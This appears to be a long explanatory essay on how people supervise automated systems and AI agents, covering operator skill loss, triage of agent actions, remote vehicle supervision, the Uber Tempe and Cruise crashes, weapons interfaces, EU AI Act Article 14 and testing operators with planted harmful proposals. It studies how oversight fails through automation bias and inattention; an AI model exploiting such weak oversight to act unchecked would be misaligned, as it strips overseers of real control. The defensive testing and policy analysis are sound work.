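Tests of people working without their usual automation are more informative. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing instrument failures. An agent operator's work is more like these tasks than like moving the controls.

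A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

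Both results suggest that skill loss is real but uneven, and that judgement may fade sooner than well-practised movements. Neither study involved people supervising AI agents. A programmer who reviews an agent's code all day still practises reading code, so some skills may last much longer than others.

### Deciding what deserves attention

Checking everything equally is rarely practical. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, though this doesn't show which approach caught more errors.

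For agents, a reasonable starting point is to rank actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Let the agent act and check a sample, such as changes to a document's formatting | Hold for the next batch, such as routine emails |
| **High stakes** | Save a copy, let the agent act and review soon, such as reorganizing a shared drive | Ask before acting, such as paying a new supplier |

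Reversibility is a useful criterion because people can often check it. For example, an engineer can find out whether a working backup exists, while reviewers may disagree about whether an action is risky. The software should also account for how much damage a delay would do. If one agent is waiting to pay a supplier and another is repeatedly sending customers the wrong invoice, the operator should stop the invoices first, even if the payment is larger.

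Batching reduces the time spent switching between tasks. Suppose 12 requests from three agents each take 20 seconds to read, and recalling what an agent was doing takes another 25 seconds after each switch. Answering the requests as they arrive takes nine minutes if every one involves a switch. Answering them in three groups, one per agent, takes just over five. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together, so that the operator can judge related actions side by side. Batching works only for actions that can wait, and a batch has to be small enough for someone to read.

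Rotating supervisors can protect both their attention and their skill. Moving to another task gives them a break from monitoring, and Mitchell and colleagues propose that they sometimes do the underlying work without AI to stay in practice. These proposals haven't been tested as schedules, although Mackworth's results support the breaks. A new operator doesn't know what the agents have been doing, so it is safer to hand over when the agents have reached a natural stopping point, with a short written list of unfinished actions and unresolved doubts.

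A company can't use any of these methods to work out how many agents to give each person. Olsen and Wood describe finding the limit directly, by adding robots until the operator gets no more done. A company could do the same with agents, but also plant harmless errors and stop adding agents when the operator starts to miss more of those errors. The operator will probably start missing more errors before output stops rising, because agents can finish work that nobody has checked properly.

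## What changes when the agent moves things in the physical world?

A company can test its operators by planting an error and blocking the action before it takes effect, but nobody can do that with a car already turning across traffic. Four differences between machines and software make machines harder to supervise.

The physical world keeps changing while an agent waits for approval. A car keeps rolling while the operator reads the prompt, and a hovering drone uses up its battery. When a coding agent stops for approval, the files stay as they are for as long as the operator likes.

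Some physical effects can't be undone. Neither can a leaked password, but software offers backups, drafts and outboxes. A robot can rehearse a movement in simulation, but it can't make the real movement provisionally and let someone review it afterwards.

Sensors show only part of the scene. A computer can list every file in a folder before deleting it, but a robot's camera can't show what is behind a box. An operator in another building sees less than someone standing nearby. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that such an operator senses everything through the interface.

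Stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and a drone that cuts its motors falls.

### How far a car travels before anyone brakes

Suppose a remote operator is watching a car that travels at 13.9 metres per second, or 50 km/h, when someone steps into the road. The operator takes 2 seconds to notice, decide and press the brake. The video takes time to arrive and the command takes time to return, which adds another 0.2 seconds. The car travels

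13.9 × (2 + 0.2) ≈ 31 metres

before it begins to brake. It then needs room to stop. If *v* is the speed, *t* the total delay and *a* the rate of braking, the whole distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*).

With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car travels another 14 metres and stops about 45 metres from where it was when the person stepped out. At 100 km/h, it travels 61 metres during the same delay and another 55 while braking.

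Network delay accounts for less than 3 of the 31 metres, so a faster network would barely help. Most of the distance comes from the human's reaction time, and 2 seconds is optimistic for someone who has watched an uneventful screen for an hour. Software that began braking after 0.2 seconds would stop the car within about 17 metres.

An approval prompt is far too slow for supervising a moving car. In the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to answer even the shortest prompt, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 227 metres in that time. In the time people took with the more informative ledger, the car would cover about 460 metres.

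Warnings about inattention are slow too. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed partly automated cars on sale around 2017 and found that manufacturers relied mainly on written instructions and on warnings that came after a driver had stopped paying attention. Tesla's system at the time began slowing the car about 30 seconds after the first warning, by which point a car at 50 km/h would have travelled more than 400 metres. Such warnings may save a driver who has fallen asleep on an empty road, but they do little to protect a pedestrian in front of the car.

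### Looking straight at the obstacle

Drivers who are watching the road can also fail to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees on a test track in a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car in front. For 76 of the drivers, in two of the three experiments, the car would not brake for an obstacle, so the driver had to.

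The drivers knew this could happen. Sixteen had read instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. The other 60 had attended a training session about a week earlier, which covered situations where they would need to step in, such as an object in the lane. Everyone knew they could steer or brake at any time, and anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder to watch the road.

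After half an hour, the car in front swerved to reveal a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same drivers' reactions in more detail. About 11 seconds before reaching the object, the drivers could have glimpsed it from a crest. The car in front then hid it until it was about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, away.

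At the maximum speed of 70 km/h, a driver who took 2 seconds to react and then braked firmly would need about 66 metres to stop. A driver who reacted only when the object reappeared therefore could not quite have stopped in time, but could still have steered around it.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The reminders generally kept drivers' eyes on the road, but some of those who crashed didn't understand that they needed to act.

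Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They responded as quickly as the other drivers and crashed at a similar rate. Some of the drivers who were free to take their hands off crashed without touching the wheel.

The drivers' expectations seem to explain the crashes. In interviews afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, even though they had been told it might not. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation crashed.

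This is good evidence that expectations matter, but the drivers rated their trust only after hitting the balloon car, when it may have been easier to say they had trusted the system than that they had frozen. They were also on their employer's test track with a safety driver in the back seat, so they could have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. On a public road, more of them might have braked just in case.

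The experiments had no group that drove manually, so they don't show how many people would have hit the object without automation. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual driving with supervised automation, using other hazards. Drivers started their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when they were supervising the car than when they were driving it. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard forced them to.

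The Volvo result also shows that companies can't rely on training alone. Training about errors had helped Skitka's students, but more than a quarter of Volvo's drivers crashed despite having learned about the car's limits. The training may still have helped some of them, since there was no comparison group of untrained drivers who faced the same obstacle without automatic braking. But the drivers seem to have been influenced more by watching the car drive faultlessly for half an hour than by the class they took the week before.

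### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes almost every part of the supervision arrangement, including the software, the operator's job and how the company checked on its operators.

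The car drove itself around a mapped route with one operator in the driver's seat. She had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard.

Until the previous autumn, Uber had split this work between two people, one watching the road and the other taking notes on a laptop. The company then introduced the tablet, which made taking notes easier, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her to look up.

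The last six seconds went as follows.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
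| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the operator turned the wheel | Steered left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (about 63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had tracked the woman for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them.

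Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that the software would detect hazards that weren't there and brake violently. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not notify her that it was waiting. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

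When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman, judging from its recorded speeds. Local police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 21 metres. Full braking at that moment might therefore have stopped the car just in time, or at least made the impact very slow. Uber had left the decision to the human operator, but a person who took 2 seconds to react couldn't have touched the pedal before the collision.

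Sounding the alert when the delay began probably wouldn't have given the operator enough time either. About 19 minutes earlier, when the software warned her that it was switching off, she took 3 seconds to take control. A useful warning would have had to come when the software first had trouble identifying what it was detecting. But a test system probably has that trouble often, and the operator would soon have started ignoring an alarm that sounded each time.

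### What Uber knew about its operator

The operator was not watching the road because, according to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she hadn't touched it. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the console. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times.

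Uber could have found this out, because a camera in the car recorded its operators. But managers seldom reviewed the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviewers found 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance.

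The car also came with Volvo's collision-avoidance system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors and had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and also found that the standard car avoided the collision or slowed down a great deal.

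The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The operator was therefore not simply in a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash, unlike the people in the delivery-drone experiment, whose last round was impossible to win. But Uber relied on the operator's attention wherever its software was weak, and did little to check whether she was attentive.

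The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. That may be only part of the explanation, because she put the phone in the console before the car left the garage. Her inattention didn't develop during that trip, although she may have learned from months of uneventful driving that she could get away with it.

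After the crash, Uber went back to having two people in each car and installed a camera that alerts them, and reports to a supervisor, when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera would probably have caught an operator who was watching television, but it wouldn't have helped the Volvo drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Other changes depended less on the operator's attention. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and kept Volvo's system on. It also changed the frequency of its own radars to stop the interference.

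Cabrall and colleagues list six ways to deal with inattentive supervisors, and the first is to avoid having people supervise at all. Fewer than about 5% of the studies they surveyed recommended this, while around 70% or more recommended supporting drivers' thinking or making better use of information about their surroundings. Perhaps researchers who study supervision tend to assume that someone has to do it. A carmaker could also let the person drive and have the software intervene only when the driver misses something, as Volvo's collision-avoidance system was designed to do.

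### Helping a robotaxi from a distance

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, and a remote operator can't react in time to a sudden hazard. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 31 metres before the operator's brake command took effect, even with a good connection. Robotaxi companies have therefore mostly given their remote staff tasks that don't require fast reactions.

According to a 2024 company post, Waymo's robotaxis contact a remote worker when a situation is unclear, such as when cones may have closed a lane. The worker looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. Waymo's software continues to drive and does not have to follow the suggestion. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes over the network, so any delay affects every movement.

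If the software can drive safely while it waits for an answer, a slow reply delays the trip but doesn't put lives at risk. But the car may have to wait where it blocks traffic, and the same event can leave many cars waiting for answers at once.

That happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across part of the city. Waymo's cars could treat an unlit junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. The company said the outage caused a surge in these requests, and that delayed responses added to congestion. Staffing based on the fan-out formula would not have allowed for so many requests at once.

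The confirmation was presumably meant to make the cars safer, and it may well have done so for a single car. A car that can already handle the junction could instead wait briefly for an answer and then proceed slowly by the normal rules. One that can't would need somewhere to wait out of the traffic.

### Weapons that someone supervises

People who supervise weapons have even less room for error, because a weapon can kill the wrong person even when it works as designed. Puscas describes three kinds of human control. Commanders can limit the weapon itself, for example by restricting the types of target it may attack. They can also limit where and for how long it operates. During use, an operator can watch the weapon through an interface and deactivate or override it.

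One advantage of the limits on the weapon and its surroundings is that people can set them before anyone is in a hurry. Suppose a ship's commander allows a defensive system to fire only at incoming missiles, in one direction, for the next hour. The commander can check whether any ferries or passenger flights will cross that area, ask for advice, and refuse to switch the system on. An operator with a few seconds to judge a mark on a screen doesn't have time to do any of this.

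A limit on target types works only if the sensors can tell the types apart, and a passenger flight may change course after the commander has checked the timetable. Puscas therefore sees the interface as a way to intervene when the plan no longer fits the situation. To intervene, the operator must notice the change and have enough time to act, but the Patriot crews had only ten seconds to veto a launch, which was not enough.

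Designers can try to help the operator by showing how the software reached its conclusion. Puscas considers this useful but warns that explanations make the interface more complex, which can weaken the control they are supposed to support. An operator with ten seconds to decide won't spend most of them studying a diagram of the evidence. The UNIDIR report is an analysis based on research and interviews, much of it about vehicles, so it identifies risks but doesn't measure how often they lead to a wrong strike.

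In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested one of these risks in a simulation. Participants briefly saw pictures of possible targets, then decided whether one of them was an enemy or a civilian and whether to kill. After their first choice, a robot agreed or disagreed with it at random. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, which made their decisions substantially less accurate.

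Participants may have had good reason to change their minds. They had seen the pictures only briefly, and when they were unsure, it made sense to consider a second opinion that might be better than their own. They couldn't tell that this one was worthless. They also weren't soldiers in a real operation, so the experiment isn't evidence of how often trained crews would change their minds.

As Puscas notes, a weapon that finds a target and leaves a person to decide whether to attack isn't autonomous in itself. That is less reassuring if the person usually adopts the machine's view when the two disagree, because the machine then in effect makes many of the decisions. Asking operators for their own judgement first, as in cognitive forcing, isn't enough to prevent this, because Holbrook's participants had already given theirs when they deferred to the machine. The interface could tell the operator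 how often the system has been right in similar conditions, and treat disagreement as a reason to hold fire until someone has better evidence.

The remote-killing experiments described earlier tested whether distance makes people feel less bad about killing. The danger here is that an operator welcomes advice because they feel how serious the decision is.

### Approving plans and limits in advance

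Since people can't approve each movement of a fast machine, they need to approve in advance what it may do. For a delivery drone, that could mean the route, the area it must stay inside, the strongest wind it may fly in and the conditions for releasing a package. The software can then enforce those limits without waiting for human approval.

Some decisions will still come up on the way, and the machine should ask about them early enough to stop if no answer comes. Suppose a pavement robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and its operators usually answer within 20 seconds. If it asks about a road crossing 30 metres before the kerb, it will often get an answer without having to slow down. If no answer has come by the time it reaches the kerb, it waits on the pavement for as long as the operator needs.

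Asking a person for approval rarely works for a hazard that a car has only just detected. The longest-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 13 seconds, less than the 16 seconds people typically needed for the shortest approval prompt. So a moving car can request approval for roadworks it knows about from a map, but it must respond on its own to a person in the road.

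An operator can also judge a plan more easily if it states what will make the machine stop. "Deliver to 14 Mill Lane" gives the operator little to assess, but the operator can question and change a limit such as "turn back if anyone is within 10 metres of the landing point". The operator should be able to see afterwards which limits the machine reached, because a drone that turns back every day probably has the wrong limit, and one that never turns back may not be checking its limits.

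### Choosing a safe state

A safe state is a condition that a machine can reach and stay in without putting anyone in serious danger. Doing nothing is often enough for a software agent, but designers have to work out the safe state of each physical machine in each situation.

| Machine | What can go wrong if it simply stops | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | Traffic hits it from behind | Slow down and pull onto the shoulder if it is clear |
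| Delivery drone | It falls | Hover, then land at a site chosen before take-off |
| Robot arm holding a heavy part | It drops the part or keeps someone trapped | Lock its joints and let people release it by hand |
| Air-defence system | An incoming missile gets through | Hold fire, keep tracking and alert a second crew |

These fallbacks can also fail. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and had the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

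Pulling over was the wrong response with someone under the car, though it is sensible after most minor collisions. The software chose its fallback using the same sensors that had just misread the situation. After contact with a person, or with something it can't identify, a car would do better to stay where it is, turn on its hazard lights and call for help, unless it has clear evidence that staying is more dangerous. A remote operator could authorize the car to move after looking underneath and around it, but cameras that don't cover the space underneath can't show whether anyone is there.

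Machines also need a safe state for when the connection fails. A drone that has lost contact with its operator can't receive landing instructions, so its fallback has to be stored on board. The fallback also has to be possible from every point on the route, which may rule out some routes.

### Separating "stop" from "take over"

In many vehicles, the same action both controls the vehicle and ends automation. The operator of Uber's car could end automated control by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. The knob handed the car back to the operator, who then had to drive it, even though people associate a red knob with an emergency stop. Pressing the brake in a Tesla both slows the car and cancels the automation.

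This is reasonable for an attentive driver whose hands are already on the wheel, but it works badly for an operator who knows only that something is wrong. That operator can sensibly ask the machine to go to its safe state, but may not know which way to steer. They could also make things worse by interrupting a correct emergency manoeuvre, for example by straightening the wheel as the machine swerves around a child.

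A stop control should require as little as possible of its user. It should work at the first press, without a confirmation step, and start the fallback that suits the situation. People near a robot should also have one, since they may see what its operator can't. After the press, the screen should show what the machine is doing, such as "Stopping, 12 metres to go", because an operator who sees no response may press again or grab the controls.

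Taking over should require more steps. Before handing over control, the system could check that the link is fast enough and slow or stop the machine. It could show the operator the machine's speed and surroundings and have them explicitly accept control. Until they do, the software should keep driving or hold the machine in a safe state, so that it never gives up control while the operator thinks it is still in charge.

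The delivery-drone experiment is a reason to offer the operator more than one real option. But when an emergency leaves only a second or two to respond, options don't help, and the machine should brake without waiting for the operator.

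## What do laws require of the interface, and how can it be tested?

Regulations limit designers' choices about how much a machine depends on its operator. The EU's AI Act, the EU's machinery rules and a US military directive require that people be able to supervise certain systems, and they all set requirements for the interface.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. An agent that collects quotes from removal firms would probably not count as high-risk, while one that screens job applicants probably would. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the wording as of July 2026.

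A high-risk system must have interface tools that let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, can build the necessary measures into it. It can also specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses the system, such as a limit on how many agents each operator supervises.

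The article then lists what the operator must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The operator must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect unexpected behaviour. For an agent, the interface would have to show which tasks the agent tends to get wrong and provide a record that a person can follow.

The operator must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The easiest way to attempt this is to show a notice such as "This agent can make mistakes", but students in Skitka's study followed just as many wrong instructions when every instruction carried the word "Verify" as they did without it.

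Operators must be able to interpret the output correctly. A screen that shows "Booking cancelled" when the agent has only sent a form would make this difficult.

Supervisors must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Disregarding a proposal takes a way to refuse it, overriding takes a way to substitute something else, and reversing takes an undo function. Because the requirement uses "or", a chance to refuse beforehand may be enough for an action that can't be reversed, such as sending an email.

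Finally, the operator must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and the system must halt in a safe state. A button that cut a flying drone's motors would not meet this requirement.

Deployers of systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, also can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under the law.

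### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

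Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. In 2029, two companies could be selling hiring agents with equally poor approval screens, and only the company with the newer product would be breaking the law. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

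### Mobile robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as warehouse robots. It excludes weapons, aircraft, most motor vehicles and machinery designed for the military or the police, so it doesn't govern robotaxis or armed drones.

The regulation introduces a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the farm machinery makers' association CEMA, the machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. A white paper by HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, adds that the supervisor must be able to receive the information remotely.

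People are bad at watching for rare events, so alerts make sense, but they work only if the system detects the problem in time. Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian.

Article 14 will not apply directly to these machines, because the Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products with their own sectoral rules. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a manufacturer could meet the supervision requirement without addressing automation bias.

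### Weapons

For US weapons, the main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, for example by clearly showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The interfaces must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

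These requirements support the directive's broader aim of letting commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before the armed forces can field certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the interface, training and procedures have been shown to allow this.

Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles do not need this senior review, but they must still meet the interface requirements and go through realistic testing. The exemption covers the weapons whose operators have the least time to intervene, such as the Patriot, whose crews have ten seconds to use their veto.

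This wording may soon change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in the summer of 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. It also notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

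### How many errors must an operator catch?

None of these texts sets a standard for how well the supervisor must perform. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't define an acceptable number of missed errors. The US directive assigns an official to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for a weapon's autonomy but sets no equivalent threshold for the person supervising the weapon.

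One reason not to put a single number in a law is that missing one error in ten might be acceptable for a tool that drafts job adverts but not for one that controls a crane. Technical standards could set different figures for different uses, and a company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that standard covers.

Progress on those standards has been slow. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) mentions a European framework and an international standard on human oversight, both still in development at the time. In July 2026, the European Union cited delays in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

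The duty concerning automation bias may be especially hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness is also a weak requirement, since the Volvo drivers who crashed had learned about their car's limits.

### Planting harmful proposals

An organization can use planted proposals like those described earlier to measure how many errors its operators catch. The software blocks these proposals whatever the operator clicks. Each one should break a clear rule. Some violations should be visible in the prompt, and others apparent only from the agent's earlier steps. In a few proposals, the agent's summary should be false.

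The operators should use the real interface under their usual time pressure. For a car or a robot, the test has to take place in a simulator or on a closed track.

Suppose operators each judge 200 proposals, of which 20 are harmful. Three of them might produce these results.

| Operator | Harmful proposals approved (of 20) | Good proposals approved (of 180) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
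| Approves everything | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| Reads each prompt | 6 | 171 | 92.5% |
| Refuses when in doubt | 2 | 138 | 78% |

The operator who approves everything is right 90% of the time but approves every unsafe action. The operator who refuses when in doubt has the lowest share of correct decisions but stops the most harm, approving only 10% of unsafe actions. The third operator approves 30% of them.

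Together with the share of good proposals approved, these rates show whether an operator is better at spotting harm or just refuses more. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = z(share of harmful proposals refused) − z(share of good proposals refused)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and a *d′* of zero means the operator can't tell harmful proposals from good ones. The operator who reads each prompt refuses 70% of the harmful proposals and 5% of the good ones, so *d′* is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. The doubtful operator refuses 90% and 23%, so *d′* is 1.28 + 0.73, or about 2.0. An interface that moved operators from the first pattern to the second would therefore make them warier, but no better at telling harmful proposals from good ones. That could still be worthwhile for bank transfers, where one bad approval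 may do more harm than 33 needless refusals.

The test should also record how long each decision takes and how sure the operator is of it. If the operator who reads each prompt felt 95% sure about approving the six harmful proposals, they would have no reason to check them again. If they felt only 55% sure, the designer could add a button that sends doubtful cases to a colleague.

Twenty planted proposals are too few to measure one person's unsafe approval rate precisely. If an operator approves six of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Even someone who caught all 20 might miss up to about 14% in the long run. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a company would need about 300 planted proposals and no misses, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Fifteen operators could review 20 each to reach that total, but the result would describe the group,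 and one careless operator could go unnoticed.

A test in which one proposal in ten is harmful probably also makes operators look better than they are. Harmful proposals are much rarer in ordinary work, and people who rarely see a problem become less likely to report one. A company could instead plant one or two harmful proposals a week in live work for several months. This would take longer but be closer to normal conditions. Operators should know that the company does this.

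### Checklist or experiment?

Langer and colleagues compare this kind of testing with a checklist, which is cheaper. An auditor could tick off that the operator has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The table lists such items beside possible tests of the same abilities.

| Ability in Article 14 | What a checklist could record | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
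| Understand the system's limits | The operator attended training | How many planted failures of a known type the operator catches |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The operator read a warning | How much more often the operator accepts a wrong answer when the agent recommends it |
| Interpret the output | The screen offers explanations | Whether the operator can predict what an action will do |
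| Disregard or override | There is a reject button | How many planted errors the operator rejects or corrects in time |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button | The time from the appearance of a hazard to a safe state |

An operator who approves everything could still meet every item in the middle column. Langer and colleagues warn that checklists may establish compliance on paper without making oversight effective. They also argue that such a list has no natural end, because an auditor could always add another item about the operator's skills or the length of a shift.

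Their doubts about experiments are mostly practical. Someone with a background in psychology or interface research has to design each experiment and interpret the results, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is unclear whether a company should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. Small businesses may be unable to afford experiments at all.

Some requirements also lack a correct answer to test against. Fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so experts may disagree about whether an operator should have overruled a hiring recommendation. This problem is smaller for many agent tasks. If the user asked for "summary totals only", an email with the raw invoices attached is plainly wrong.

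The burden may be smaller in those cases too. People typically needed 33 seconds per decision with the ledger, so 200 decisions would take just under two hours. Writing convincing harmful proposals would take longer, but a provider could write them once and share them with its customers, as long as operators don't see them in advance.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. Because a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong, it would be safer to require an experiment wherever a missed error could cause serious or permanent harm.

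The paper is a short argument with no data on how audits work in practice. Its most worrying point is that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its form of oversight was the best available.

### Does requiring oversight excuse bad systems?

Some critics think these laws could do harm. Ben Green's 2021 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people generally can't do the oversight such policies expect of them. It adds that the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable, since an official can point to the person assigned to check them. That person may end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP,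 quotes a similar complaint that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims there is no evidence that oversight works. This is too strong, because volunteers in the invoice experiment refused about three-quarters of the malicious proposals when they had a good prompt. But Green's argument requires only that people can't supervise some systems and that a rule lets companies sell those systems anyway.

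Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, so a system that nobody can supervise should fail the requirement, whatever controls its interface offers. The Act separately requires risk management, accuracy and robustness, and it directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those measures. Dropping the oversight duty could also leave some systems with nobody able to stop them.

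This reply works only if someone is willing to conclude that a system has failed. A regulator who accepts a training certificate and a stop button will approve the systems Green worries about. Green proposes that public agencies should have to produce evidence that their oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. Tests with planted errors could supply that evidence. If a robot's operators missed half the hazards in a simulator, the manufacturer would have to slow the robot down, give it an automatic brake or keep people out of its path before selling it.
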